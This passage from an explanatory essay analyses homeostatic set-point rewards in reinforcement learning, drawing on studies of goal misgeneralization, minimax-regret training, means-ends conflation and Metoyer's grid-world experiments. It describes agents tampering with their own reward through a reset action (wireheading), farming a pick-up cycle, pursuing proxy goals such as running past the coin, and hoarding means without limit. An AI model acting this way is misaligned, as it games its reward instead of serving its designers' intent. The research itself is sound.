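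Normalization can change where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* examines a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, where training settles at a balance between two answers. The paper calculates that normalization shifts this balance by up to 0.19, and language models trained this way came within 0.01 of the predictions.

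A set-point reward could produce a similar shift if the forager had no gauge and had to use the same probability of eating at every level. If it spent half its time at level 4 and half at level 10, the updates without normalization would favour eating by 33 to 3. With normalization by group, they would cancel, or favour resting if the forager spent slightly more than half its time at level 10.

### Observing the level

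A forager without a gauge cannot reliably stop at the right level, no matter how its designer treats the rewards. To keep its level steady on average, it would have to eat on one step in three. If it chose those steps at random, its level would drift, with a standard deviation of about 14 after 100 steps. With a memory, it could avoid the drift by eating on exactly every third step, but it would then stay near whatever level it started from, and a single spoiled meal would lower its level permanently.

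Keramati and Gutkin assume the agent observes its internal state fully. They suggest a version with noisy observation might help explain distorted self-perception in disorders such as anorexia. Designers of artificial agents usually supply the internal level as an input. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal whose network had 69 inputs. Of these, 27 described its body and movement, 40 described the food around it, and 2 gave its levels of two nutrients.

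Ávila Pires and colleagues put the requirement in a general form. In one of their examples, an agent has to collect exactly three apples. If it observes only the room, it may be unable to tell whether it already has two apples or three. They therefore add a number to its observations, which they call the stock, and which changes with each reward r:

c' = (c + r)/γ

Without discounting, the stock is a running total. If it starts at −3 and each apple adds 1, an agent that aims for a stock of zero stops after collecting three apples. If the stock starts at −2, the same agent stops after two. For many objectives of this kind, there is an optimal fixed rule, but it has to depend on the stock as well as the environment.

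They also prove a theorem that converts such an objective into an ordinary reward. If the agent is to maximize the expected value of some function f of its final stock, the reward for a step from c to c' is proportional to

αf(c') − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

Here α is a number for which f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0) at every c. The forager's stock is its deviation from the set point, h − 10, and f is the negative of the drive. Without discounting, α is 1 and the formula becomes D(h) − D(h'). Ávila Pires and colleagues note that Keramati and Gutkin used the same construction. The undiscounted reward thus favors finishing near the target, which agrees with the telescoping sum. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe how far the forager is from the target.

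In an endless task with discounting, the theorem covers a set-point reward only if f has a maximum steepness. The absolute deviation meets this condition, but the squared deviation does not, because it gets steeper without limit. Discounting also makes the stock, unlike an ordinary energy level, grow by a factor of 1/γ at each step, so an uncorrected deviation gets larger over time.

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the idea on a grid of 16 squares, with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another. They trained the agent 30 times and asked each network for eight different totals between −8 and 7. On average the networks missed by no more than 0.15. They report that, besides receiving the stock as an input, the agent had to start training episodes from randomly chosen stocks so that it learned to handle a variety of them.

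### Guarantees about returns and about policies

A drive-reduction reward limits how much any policy can earn from it, which helps when an agent also has another task. In Metoyer's environments, an agent that failed the task could earn at most 0.75 in an episode, and at least one successful route earned more than that in each of the 200 layouts sampled per environment. An optimal agent that could observe everything would therefore complete the task and not just tend to its needs. The calculation does not show whether a training algorithm would find that policy.

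Limiting the reward also doesn't limit behaviour. A forager that started at level 10 and ate 100 meals in a row would reach level 210 and a total reward of −40,000, because the reward has a maximum but no minimum. That penalty would change the policy only if training were still going on, so a forager with frozen weights would keep eating.

The forager can learn from the penalty to stop eating only if three conditions hold. The return must be lower the longer the forager spends away from the target, through discounting or a direct penalty. The policy must observe or infer the forager's level. Training must include both eating and resting on each side of the set point, with enough samples to outweigh the noise.

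If training covers only levels 0 to 8 and counts only immediate rewards, eating is better at every level, though its margin falls from 57 at level 0 to 9 at level 8. Normalizing by group removes this decline. The advantages are then identical to those for a set point of 100, or for a reward of one point per meal with no set point. Given the same initial weights and random draws, all three rewards would produce the same network.

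## How "up to the target" can be learned as "more"

A set-point reward falls with every surplus meal, so the reward is not at fault if a forager keeps eating once it is full. A forager trained only at levels from 0 to 8 has never lost points by eating. At level 12, it may be competently repeating what earned it points at level 4 rather than acting at random.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

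Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated it in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They define it as a failure in which an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something other than its training reward.

Their best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin, worth 10 points, is the only reward. During training it was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end, because it had learned to go right. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it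 got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

Lucky successes can hide the problem. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent picked up the misplaced coin in 59.13% of layouts, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The difference could be because the agent was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

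A wrong reward is a different fault from misgeneralization. Suppose a designer adds the constant bonus for tasty food, and the forager settles at level 12. It scores well on the reward it received and fails only by the designer's intentions. An agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on its own training reward. For example, a forager with the correct reward that eats its way from level 10 to level 210 loses 40,000 points. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues did not define how low the reward has to be to count as misgeneralization, but few thresholds would exclude a loss that large.

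Goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) compares two failures of one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully around the obstacles and kept losing points, although it could observe its reward. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it did more damage, since an agent that stands still loses no points. For a failure to count, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning. They do not require it to represent a goal internally, so a policy can misgeneralize without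 being a learned optimizer.

### Training that never reaches surplus

Suppose the forager always has food within reach and trains in episodes of three steps, starting at level 4 or below. If it starts at level 4 and eats at every step, it chooses at levels 4, 6 and 8 and finishes at level 10. It never makes a choice at level 9 or above, however randomly it acts.

Two rules, "always eat" and "eat while below 10", therefore earn identical returns. From level 4, both collect 20, 12 and 4 points. Neither more episodes of the same kind nor more exploration can distinguish them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. If the forager then starts at level 10 and acts for 100 steps, "eat while below 10" keeps it between 9 and 11, while "always eat" takes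 it to 210.

A forager can reach a high level without having a goal. If its network produced noise at unfamiliar readings, it would eat half the time, gain half a unit per step on average, and reach about level 60. Because the forager has only two actions, "always eat" could also be a habit, which a test with free food in a new place would reveal.

An agent can end up training only on deficits, even if its designer didn't intend that, because its lack of skill limits what it experiences. In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, an agent gets reward for chopping trees, and the trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The best policy is to chop only while trees are plentiful. At first the agent was so bad at chopping that there were usually ten trees, so getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it was competent, it felled nearly everything and got almost no reward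 for a long time. Because it was still learning, it eventually stopped chopping when six or fewer trees were left. In a version where felled forests could not regrow, the trees died out permanently. A forager could similarly spend its early training hungry and encounter surplus only after it has become good at eating.

### How much surplus experience is enough

Some surplus in training is better than none, but the amount needed depends on what the policy can observe. Suppose episodes last one step and start at level 4 or level 10, with a share q of them at level 10. A forager without a gauge has a single probability p of eating, and its average reward is

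(1 − q) · [20p − 13(1 − p)] + q · [−4p − (1 − p)]

Raising p changes this average at a rate of 33(1 − q) − 3q, or 33 − 36q. Training therefore pushes the forager towards eating as long as fewer than 33/36 of its episodes, about 92%, start in surplus. If the algorithm normalizes the advantages at each level separately, the two gaps count equally, and training pushes the forager away from eating once more than half of its episodes start in surplus.

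The 92% is so high because level 10 is right at the set point, where a surplus meal costs little. Surplus further from the target has more influence:

| Surplus episodes start at | Eating minus resting | Surplus share at which the push reverses | Same, with normalized advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10 | −3 | 92% | 50% |
| Level 14 | −27 | 55% | 50% |
| Level 20 | −63 | 34% | 50% |

A forager with a gauge can do better, because it can eat at level 4 and rest at level 10. If its policy were a table with a separate entry for each level, every surplus episode would favour resting at that episode's level, and the forager would eventually learn to rest there even if only a small share of episodes were surplus ones.

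A network shares its weights between levels, so this is not guaranteed. The smallest network that could use a gauge has two weights. One, b, is a general tendency to eat, and the network adds the other, w, when the forager is hungry. The probability of eating is σ(b) at level 10 and σ(b + w) at level 4, where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Both weights start at zero, so the forager initially eats half the time. The network can represent the correct policy, with b far below zero and w large enough to outweigh it.

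Suppose 1% of episodes start in surplus. At the start of training, the push towards eating at level 4 outweighs the push towards resting at level 10 by 33 × 0.99 to 3 × 0.01, or 1,089 to 1. Both act on b, so b rises. If the forager follows the average update exactly, its probability of eating at level 10 rises above 99% before it starts to fall. By then the forager hardly ever tries resting there, and the corrective push is about 100,000 times weaker than the push the forager received at the start. If half the episodes start in surplus, the probability peaks at about 85% and starts to fall much sooner.

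A developer who stopped training near the peak would have a forager that eats when full, even though it had a gauge, had experienced surplus and could have represented the right policy. The developer would have trouble detecting this from the training score, because always eating averages 19.76 points per episode and the best policy averages 19.79.

### Choosing the situations in which the agent does worst

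Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They consider an environment with many possible layouts, a true goal and a proxy goal. In some layouts, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In others, which they call distinguishing, a policy can be best for the proxy but fall short on the true goal by more than some amount C.

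Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, distinguishing layouts make up a share α of training and a share β of deployment, and training finds some policy within ε of the best training return. Their first theorem states that if α is no greater than ε, training might find a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best true return by more than βC. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Its likelihood depends on which policies training favours, such as those with simpler goals.

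Their remedy is to change the training objective to minimizing worst-case regret. A policy's regret in a layout is how far its return falls short of the return of the best policy for that layout. An adversary, in practice another program, picks the layouts where the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. Their second theorem is that a policy within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever the mix of layouts there. This holds because, if the policy can observe the layout, some policy has no regret in any layout. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has at most ε regret in any layout.

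An adversary facing a forager that always eats would find no regret at level 4, but 3 points at level 10 and 63 at level 20. It would therefore start more and more episodes in surplus until the forager learned to rest when in surplus.

The guarantee weakens if the policy cannot observe the situation. A forager without a gauge minimizes its worst-case regret over levels 4 and 10 by eating 11 times in 12, for a regret of 2.75 at both levels. If it then lived only at level 10, it would score 2.75 points less per step than if it always rested. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive a corrected bound that includes this gap.

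The researchers tested the idea with a simulated mouse in mazes on a 13 × 13 grid. In one environment, the mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In a third, the mouse needed keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening the chests. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the mouse on distinguishing mazes alone.

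Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes produced mice that went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in the keys environment, but only about 1% in the dish environment. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training layouts greatly improved the results, so evidently no single share is safe for every environment.

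All the regret-based methods prevented misgeneralization in the corner environment with a 1% share of distinguishing mazes. The most capable adversary, which could edit mazes and was given the best possible return for each, prevented it in all three environments at every share above zero. When that adversary had to estimate the best return from the mouse's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys environment. In the distinguishing mazes there, chests were scarce and the mouse seldom achieved a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated how far the mouse fell short of the best return.

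Longer training helped somewhat. In the dish environment, agents given ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing mazes gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most regret-based methods had in 200 million. The proxy's prominence in the input also mattered. The researchers had repeated the dish's position in six channels of the mouse's input and the cheese's in only one. With a single channel for each, all the methods were fairly robust even at small shares. A forager whose input contains dozens of numbers about food and one about its own energy may be at a similar disadvantage.

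Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried having the adversary pick the situations with the lowest return instead of the highest regret. In most runs, around 80% of the adversary's stored mazes had cheese that the mouse could not reach, so the mouse could learn nothing from them.

A designer of set-point rewards has an advantage over a maze designer, because surplus states are easy to identify and the drive function gives the correct reward for them. The designer can start some episodes well above the target without using an adversary. Excesses the designer has not thought of are harder to handle, because the adversary could amplify distinguishing mazes only if the original mixture contained some or its edits could create them.

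### Goals that persist from earlier training

Adding surplus late in training may work less well than including it from the start. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what agents retain from one stage of training to the next. Their agents saw images of small mazes and earned a point for reaching an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which made 108 agents. A larger set of 298 included agents that had trained with an irrelevant object in view. The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours and shapes that no agent had pursued in training.

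Training did not determine what an agent should do when it saw two objects, but its choices were orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. So a forager that has never been in surplus may well behave systematically when it is, though the experiment does not show what pattern it would follow.

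Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, although neither feature earned it any reward in the second stage. Early goals could also block later ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross favoured red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain the blocking with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features only until their sum reaches a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives 2 to red and 2 to diamond. A red cross then already has a value of 2, so training on it next adds only 1 to red and 1 to cross. Training on the red cross from the start would have given cross a value of 2.

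A forager trained first on deficits could learn to value food in this way, and would then gain little from consulting its gauge in later deficit episodes. Surplus episodes are a stronger corrective than anything in most of Brown and Young's experiments, though, because a full forager loses points every time it eats. Their agents usually had no chance to pursue the old object in the second stage, so they lost no points for favouring it. The order of the stages also mattered less than the blocking might suggest. A version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, while a version that used only the last stage was clearly worse. All the agents had the same architecture, with one random seed each, and no amount of any object counted as enough. The experiments therefore tested which things an agent pursues after training, not how much of them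 it pursues.

### Means without a target

A forager that reliably stops eating at level 10 can still acquire too much of something else. Suppose it can store a meal in a larder, which takes one step and lowers its energy by 1, as resting does. At level 4, storing earns −13 and eating earns 20, so training discourages storing when the forager is hungry. At level 10, storing earns −1, the same as resting. The set point applies to energy, not to stored meals, so if only immediate rewards count, the reward gives a full forager no reason to stop storing, however many meals the larder holds. If later rewards count too, the reward slightly favours storing, because a stored meal might prevent a deficit.

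A training larder with room for only two meals creates an ambiguity similar to the one in the three-step episodes. "Keep two meals in store" and "store every meal you can" earn the same rewards, even if training covers every energy level from 0 to 20.

Agents trained on correct rewards have confused means with ends in this way. In a game designed by Shah and colleagues, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected the agent, and a collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. An agent trained in 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so it had learned something between "prefer shields while there are monsters" and "prefer shields". Agents trained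 in 100-step episodes had spent time without monsters during training, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar result with keys and chests. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because it encountered them more often than it was rewarded.

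### When the reward itself pays for means

Those agents went wrong under a reward for ends alone. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when the reward itself includes means. This is a wrong reward, not goal misgeneralization, but it shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can do serious harm.

They distinguish the reward of a state, which is what it is worth in itself, from its value, which includes the rewards it leads to. A faulty reward conflates the two if it is a blend of them:

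(1 − β) · reward + β · value

Here β is the degree of conflation, from just above 0 to 1. (It is unrelated to the share of layouts in the maze theorem.) Their example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with a large reward M. It returns from the goal to the common state.

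Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1%. An agent that always moves on takes 102 steps on average for each round trip and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose a faulty reward gives 1 for the intermediate state, a twentieth of what it gives for the goal. The round trip earns 21 by this reward, about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state forever earns 1 per step. The agent that maximizes the faulty reward stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues proved that any fixed degree of conflation, however small, has this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

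They expect the problem wherever an agent can only rarely visit the most rewarding states but can stay for a long time in useful, unrewarding ones. Set-point rewards meet the first condition, because the forager earns its largest rewards by closing a deficit and can't close the same deficit twice without going hungry in between. Starting at level 4, it can earn at most 36 points from its energy, however long it lives. Without discounting, a bonus of 0.1 per step for having a full larder would add up to more than that after 360 steps.

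The forager's drive offers some protection that the three-state example lacks, because the penalty for neglecting hunger rises with every step, while the penalty for neglecting the goal in that example stays at 1 point per step. Suppose a faulty reward gives the forager 12 points for each step it spends beside its larder, and it has to leave the larder to eat. If only immediate rewards count, it leaves when the advantage of eating, 57 − 6h, exceeds 12, which happens at level 7 and below instead of at level 9 and below. It would live a little hungrier than intended but would not starve. The squared drive limits how far the larder can displace eating, but it doesn't limit the size of the larder.

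Designers often deliberately reward the means to a goal, to speed up learning. They can also do it by accident when they learn a reward from people's choices, because people choose with the future in mind. Someone comparing two clips of the forager might well prefer the one that ends with a full larder. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people choose between single steps with the future in mind, and the learning method assumes they are judging only immediate reward, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which completely conflates means with ends. They cite an agent in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to climb a ladder to get a key. Trained on a learned reward, it climbed to the top rung, where that reward was high, and stayed there.

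Under the potential-based bonus of Ng, Harada and Russell, the forager would gain points when its larder filled and lose them when the larder emptied, so it could not earn points repeatedly for the same meals.

### Insurance and hoarding

Storing food is sometimes sensible. The forager has to eat on one step in three to stay near its set point, so if it knows that it will find no food for 30 steps, it needs ten stored meals, and an eleventh would be wasted. If the shortage might last 60 steps, the right number could be anything up to 20, depending on how likely that is and how much effort storing takes.

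When the need is uncertain, the first stores provide most of the protection. The forager with a 1% chance of losing its food supply had reason to build two stores, giving up 0.01 points for each. If the risk were below about 0.03%, even the first store would use more points than it saved. The number of stores worth building depends on the risk, the points each one uses and what the forager already has.

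A tester can use that to tell insurance from storing for its own sake, provided the policy can observe the changes:

| Change to the environment | Stores as insurance | Stores for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Food becomes permanently available | Stops storing | Keeps storing |
| The hard season becomes half as long | Stores about half as much | Stores as much as before |
| Hunger strikes beside a full larder | Eats from the larder | May save the food and go hungry |

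The agent that collected shields after the last monster had gone fails the first of these tests, and the agent that collected twice as many keys as it could use fails a version of the second.

A forager can also build a very large larder without any mistake in learning, because the optimal policy for a set-point reward maximizes the score, so it keeps building stores if there is no penalty for doing so. More varied training would only bring the forager closer to that policy. The designer would have to change the reward, for example by penalizing the effort of storing or by giving the larder its own set point. With a set point for the larder, the forager would still have reason to keep acquiring fences, spare larders and land to build them on, since these all help keep the larder full. An effort penalty covers more of these cases, because acquiring almost anything takes effort, but the designer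 has to set it high enough to outweigh small reductions in risk and low enough that the forager still prepares for winter.

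## Experiments with agents trained on set-point rewards

Several researchers have trained networks on set-point rewards. Most of them wanted to model animals or improve a training method, so they seldom tested whether the agents had bounded motives or were maximizers.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

Metoyer tested whether capping a reward stops a learning agent from exploiting it, using two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares. Solving a puzzle earns between 0.1 and 1 point, and faster solutions earn more.

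Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount at every step, up to a maximum of 1. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1. Picking up an object or opening a door reduced the corresponding need to 0. The set point was 0, and a need could not fall below it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, and the reward at each step was the reduction in drive. The network received the levels of the three needs as inputs.

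In some runs, Metoyer let the agents tamper with their own reward signal, a behavior researchers call wireheading. One of the seven actions, which otherwise did nothing, set all three needs to zero. Taking it on the first step earned 0.75 points, the most any policy can earn from its needs in an episode.

The reset gave the agents no good reason to abandon the puzzle. In a smaller version of DoorKey, Metoyer calculated that the best policy pressed it once or twice and then went to the goal. Pressing improved the score by only 0.012 points when needs grew slowly and by 0.048 when they grew faster. Yet the agents that had the reset action almost never learned to solve either puzzle:

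| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Advantages normalized | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Each count is out of 20 training runs that differed only in their random seed. Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the puzzle in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and in 71 of 80 without it. In the first row's setting, agents that had no needs and were rewarded only for solving the puzzle succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Having needs therefore made agents more likely to solve the puzzle when they had to meet those needs in the world, and less likely when they could reset them.

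### Whether these agents wanted more

The agents picked up the key in most DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only 14–17% of them, and usually wandered until time was nearly up. This differs from the behavior that the word "wireheading" suggests, where an agent presses a button again and again for more satisfaction.

In the four DoorKey settings with the reset, the agents' policies were close to random at the end of training. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and with seven actions it can be at most 1.946. The median entropy was between 1.844 and 1.935 with the reset, and between 0.067 and 1.138 without it.

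A policy maximizing relief could press the reset at every step. It would earn 0.75 points on the first press and then hold its needs at zero, which reaches the cap exactly. A policy choosing at random would press on 14.3% of steps. The trained agents pressed less often than chance when needs grew slowly, on 6.1% or 9.6% of steps, and on 27.0% or 18.9% when needs grew faster.

Agents pressed more when their needs grew faster. For those trained without normalized advantages, the entropies suggest that training changed how often they pressed but hardly taught them when to press. A policy that pressed on 9.6% of steps, whatever its needs, and chose evenly among the other six actions would have an entropy of 1.936. A policy that pressed equally often, but only at well-chosen moments, would have an entropy of about 1.62. The agents that pressed on 9.6% of steps had a median entropy of 1.935. In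 the other setting without normalization, the agents' median was 1.934, compared with 1.938 for a fixed rate and 1.45 for well-timed presses. The agents with normalized advantages had entropies 0.03 to 0.05 below the figure for a fixed rate, so they may have timed their presses slightly.

The returns also count against the idea that the agents wanted ever more reward. When Metoyer ran the final policies on 200 sampled layouts, they earned 93–96% of the cap on reward from their needs, or 0.69 to 0.72 points after discounting, and almost nothing from the puzzle. The best successful routes on the same layouts earned at least 1.46 points. An agent that competently pursued total reward would have solved the puzzle, and one that competently pursued relief would have pressed at once and kept pressing. These agents did neither, so the experiment shows that the learning algorithm fell short of the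 best policy for a bounded reward, not that it produced a policy with an open-ended motive.

Metoyer suggests an untested explanation. A nearly random policy presses the reset often enough to collect most of the cap, so training can gain little more reward from meeting the needs. The reward for reaching the goal is rare, and the frequent small rewards for relief may mask it. The training records are consistent with this explanation. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, typically within the first 30,000 of 2 million steps. Of the 77 that reached it but failed to solve the puzzle reliably, only 7 had partly learned the task before getting worse, so most had never learned it, rather than learning it and then abandoning it for the reset.

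Charging for each press solved the problem:

| Price per press | DoorKey runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the smaller version of the puzzle, the best policy stops pressing when the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. At a penalty of 0.01 it presses once, but the trained agents pressed about 27 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.27 points. At 0.1, a random policy, which presses about 91 times in a full episode, would lose about 9 points, far more than it could gain by meeting its needs. Seven of the 20 agents still pressed at least once per episode at that penalty, but all 20 solved the puzzle.

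The experiment cannot distinguish most of the dispositions that a set-point reward might produce. The needs stopped at their set point, so no agent was ever in surplus. The reset resembles the switch that sets the forager's gauge to 10, but the agents had it throughout training. A reward-seeker and a policy with a motive for low readings would therefore both have learned to use it.

### Picking up the same key again

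Some DoorKey agents without the reset went wrong in another way. They dropped the key and picked it up again, over and over, for the whole episode. Metoyer calls this farming. It became more common as needs grew faster:

| Growth of the needs per step | Runs that ended in farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |

All the agents in this table trained with normalized advantages. At a growth rate of 1/40 and with three weights on the needs, 27 of 60 agents trained with normalization farmed, and none of the 60 trained without it did. Metoyer repeated the comparison at one weight and again found that 9 of 20 agents farmed with normalization and none of 20 without it.

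Farming does not increase total reward, because a pick-up only restores the reward the agent lost while the need was growing. Faster growth does make each reward more noticeable. After four steps of growth from zero, a pick-up gives a reward of 0.0006 at a growth rate of 1/160 and 0.04 at 1/20. But the farmer neglects its other two needs, which rise to near their maximum. Metoyer found that nine farmers from runs with growth of 1/20 had an average return of −0.94. Even their best unsuccessful episode returned −0.54.

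For comparison, Metoyer trained agents with a constant bonus for each pick-up and no set point, without normalization. All 20 farmed, picking things up about 297 times per episode and scoring about 77 points. Their farming is easy to explain, because each pick-up added to their reward, whereas the agents trained on the drive-reduction reward had learned a cycle that lost them reward.

The farmers might have valued pick-ups for their own sake, so they are better candidates for an open-ended motive than the agents with the reset. But their need kept returning, so a policy that aimed only to keep that need low would also have picked up the key many times. Freezing the network and stopping the needs from growing could distinguish the two motives, but Metoyer did not run this test. Under those conditions, a policy with a bounded motive would pick up the key once and leave it, while a maximizer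 of pick-ups would continue.

Farming did not persist in KeyCorridor. At the fastest growth rate, the median agent peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode early in training, but by the end agents typically made one or two and solved the puzzle. Continued training on the same reward therefore removed the cycle in KeyCorridor but not in the other environment.

### Predictions that failed

Metoyer recorded predictions before most rounds of training and later grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 failed. Several of the failed hypotheses were about why the agents made mistakes. One formula was meant to predict farming from the growth rate, the discount factor and the weight on the needs. It implied that lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 would reduce farming to at most 2 runs in 10, but the count stayed at 7. Metoyer also suspected that agents farmed because they discovered the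 cycle before the goal. But when agents started in the room with the goal early in training, 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise.

The hypothesis that continually growing needs speed up learning by giving the agent a sense of urgency also failed. Agents whose needs grew back took a median of about 312,000 steps to learn DoorKey, compared with about 283,000 for agents whose needs did not grow. The needs seem to have helped by rewarding the agent once for the key and once for the door, which a designer could do without any set point.

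Other predictions also failed, including that a penalty of 0.1 would be too low to restore the task and that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. Metoyer's results are therefore stronger evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it. All the agents also trained with nearly the same PPO settings. Metoyer did not vary PPO's small entropy bonus, which could have greatly affected the policies that ended up almost random.

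### Agents that did not learn the target

Other things besides the reset can stop an agent from learning a set-point reward. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) introduces a set of small grid worlds that test agents on bounded goals. In the homeostasis task, an agent gains points for eating and loses points whenever its food level is outside a set range. It observes its food level along with its surroundings. A separate task rewards eating without limit.

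Pihlakas trained agents for about a million steps with three standard algorithms: PPO, A2C, which is another policy-gradient method, and DQN, which learns the value of each action. Each algorithm used three kinds of network. The table compares the best of the nine with an agent that acted at random and one that followed hand-written rules:

| Task | Random | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
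|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food, changing layouts | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Homeostasis, changing layouts | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Homeostasis, one fixed layout | −90.75 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis, changing layouts | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

DQN agents learned to eat almost perfectly when more food was always better, but when the layout changed, they regulated their food level no better than chance. PPO agents showed a similar contrast in the fixed layout, scoring 16 to 18 on unlimited food and −91 to −92 on homeostasis. They could find food but did not learn to keep their food level within limits.

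Pihlakas designed the homeostasis task so that an agent that simply maximized eating would fail, but an agent can also score low by eating too little. The environment records penalties for deficiency and excess separately, but the published averages combine them, so they do not show which mistake the agents made. In the fixed layout, two A2C networks averaged exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. They probably repeated the same behaviour in every episode, but the averages do not show what it was.

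Goal misgeneralization requires competence, so an agent that never learned to do well on its training reward cannot be an example of it. The result still shows that a set-point reward can be much harder to learn than an unlimited one in the same world. If a developer stopped training after a million steps, the agent would have no reliable limit on eating, even though the reward had included one throughout.

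### Agents that kept near the target

With more training, agents can learn to regulate themselves well. Yoshida and colleagues simulated a four-legged animal living among ten red and ten blue food balls, each supplying one of two nutrients. Both nutrients had a set point of zero. Eating a ball raised the level of its nutrient by 0.1, metabolism slowly lowered both levels, and the animal died if either level left the range from −1 to 1. The reward was mainly the reduction in drive, with small penalties for bad posture and effort. They trained each network with PPO for up to 150 million steps, and each episode started with nutrient levels between −1/6 and 1/6, so surplus was common.

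Trained animals short of the blue nutrient mostly ate blue balls, and those short of the red nutrient mostly ate red ones. In a version where a surplus of one nutrient made up for a deficit of the other, the animals ate only when they were short of both. This is the best evidence in these studies that a network trained by policy gradients can learn to refrain from eating when there is a surplus. It rules out a policy that eats regardless of nutrient levels, but it does not distinguish a bounded motive from a pair of habits, because the set point never moved.

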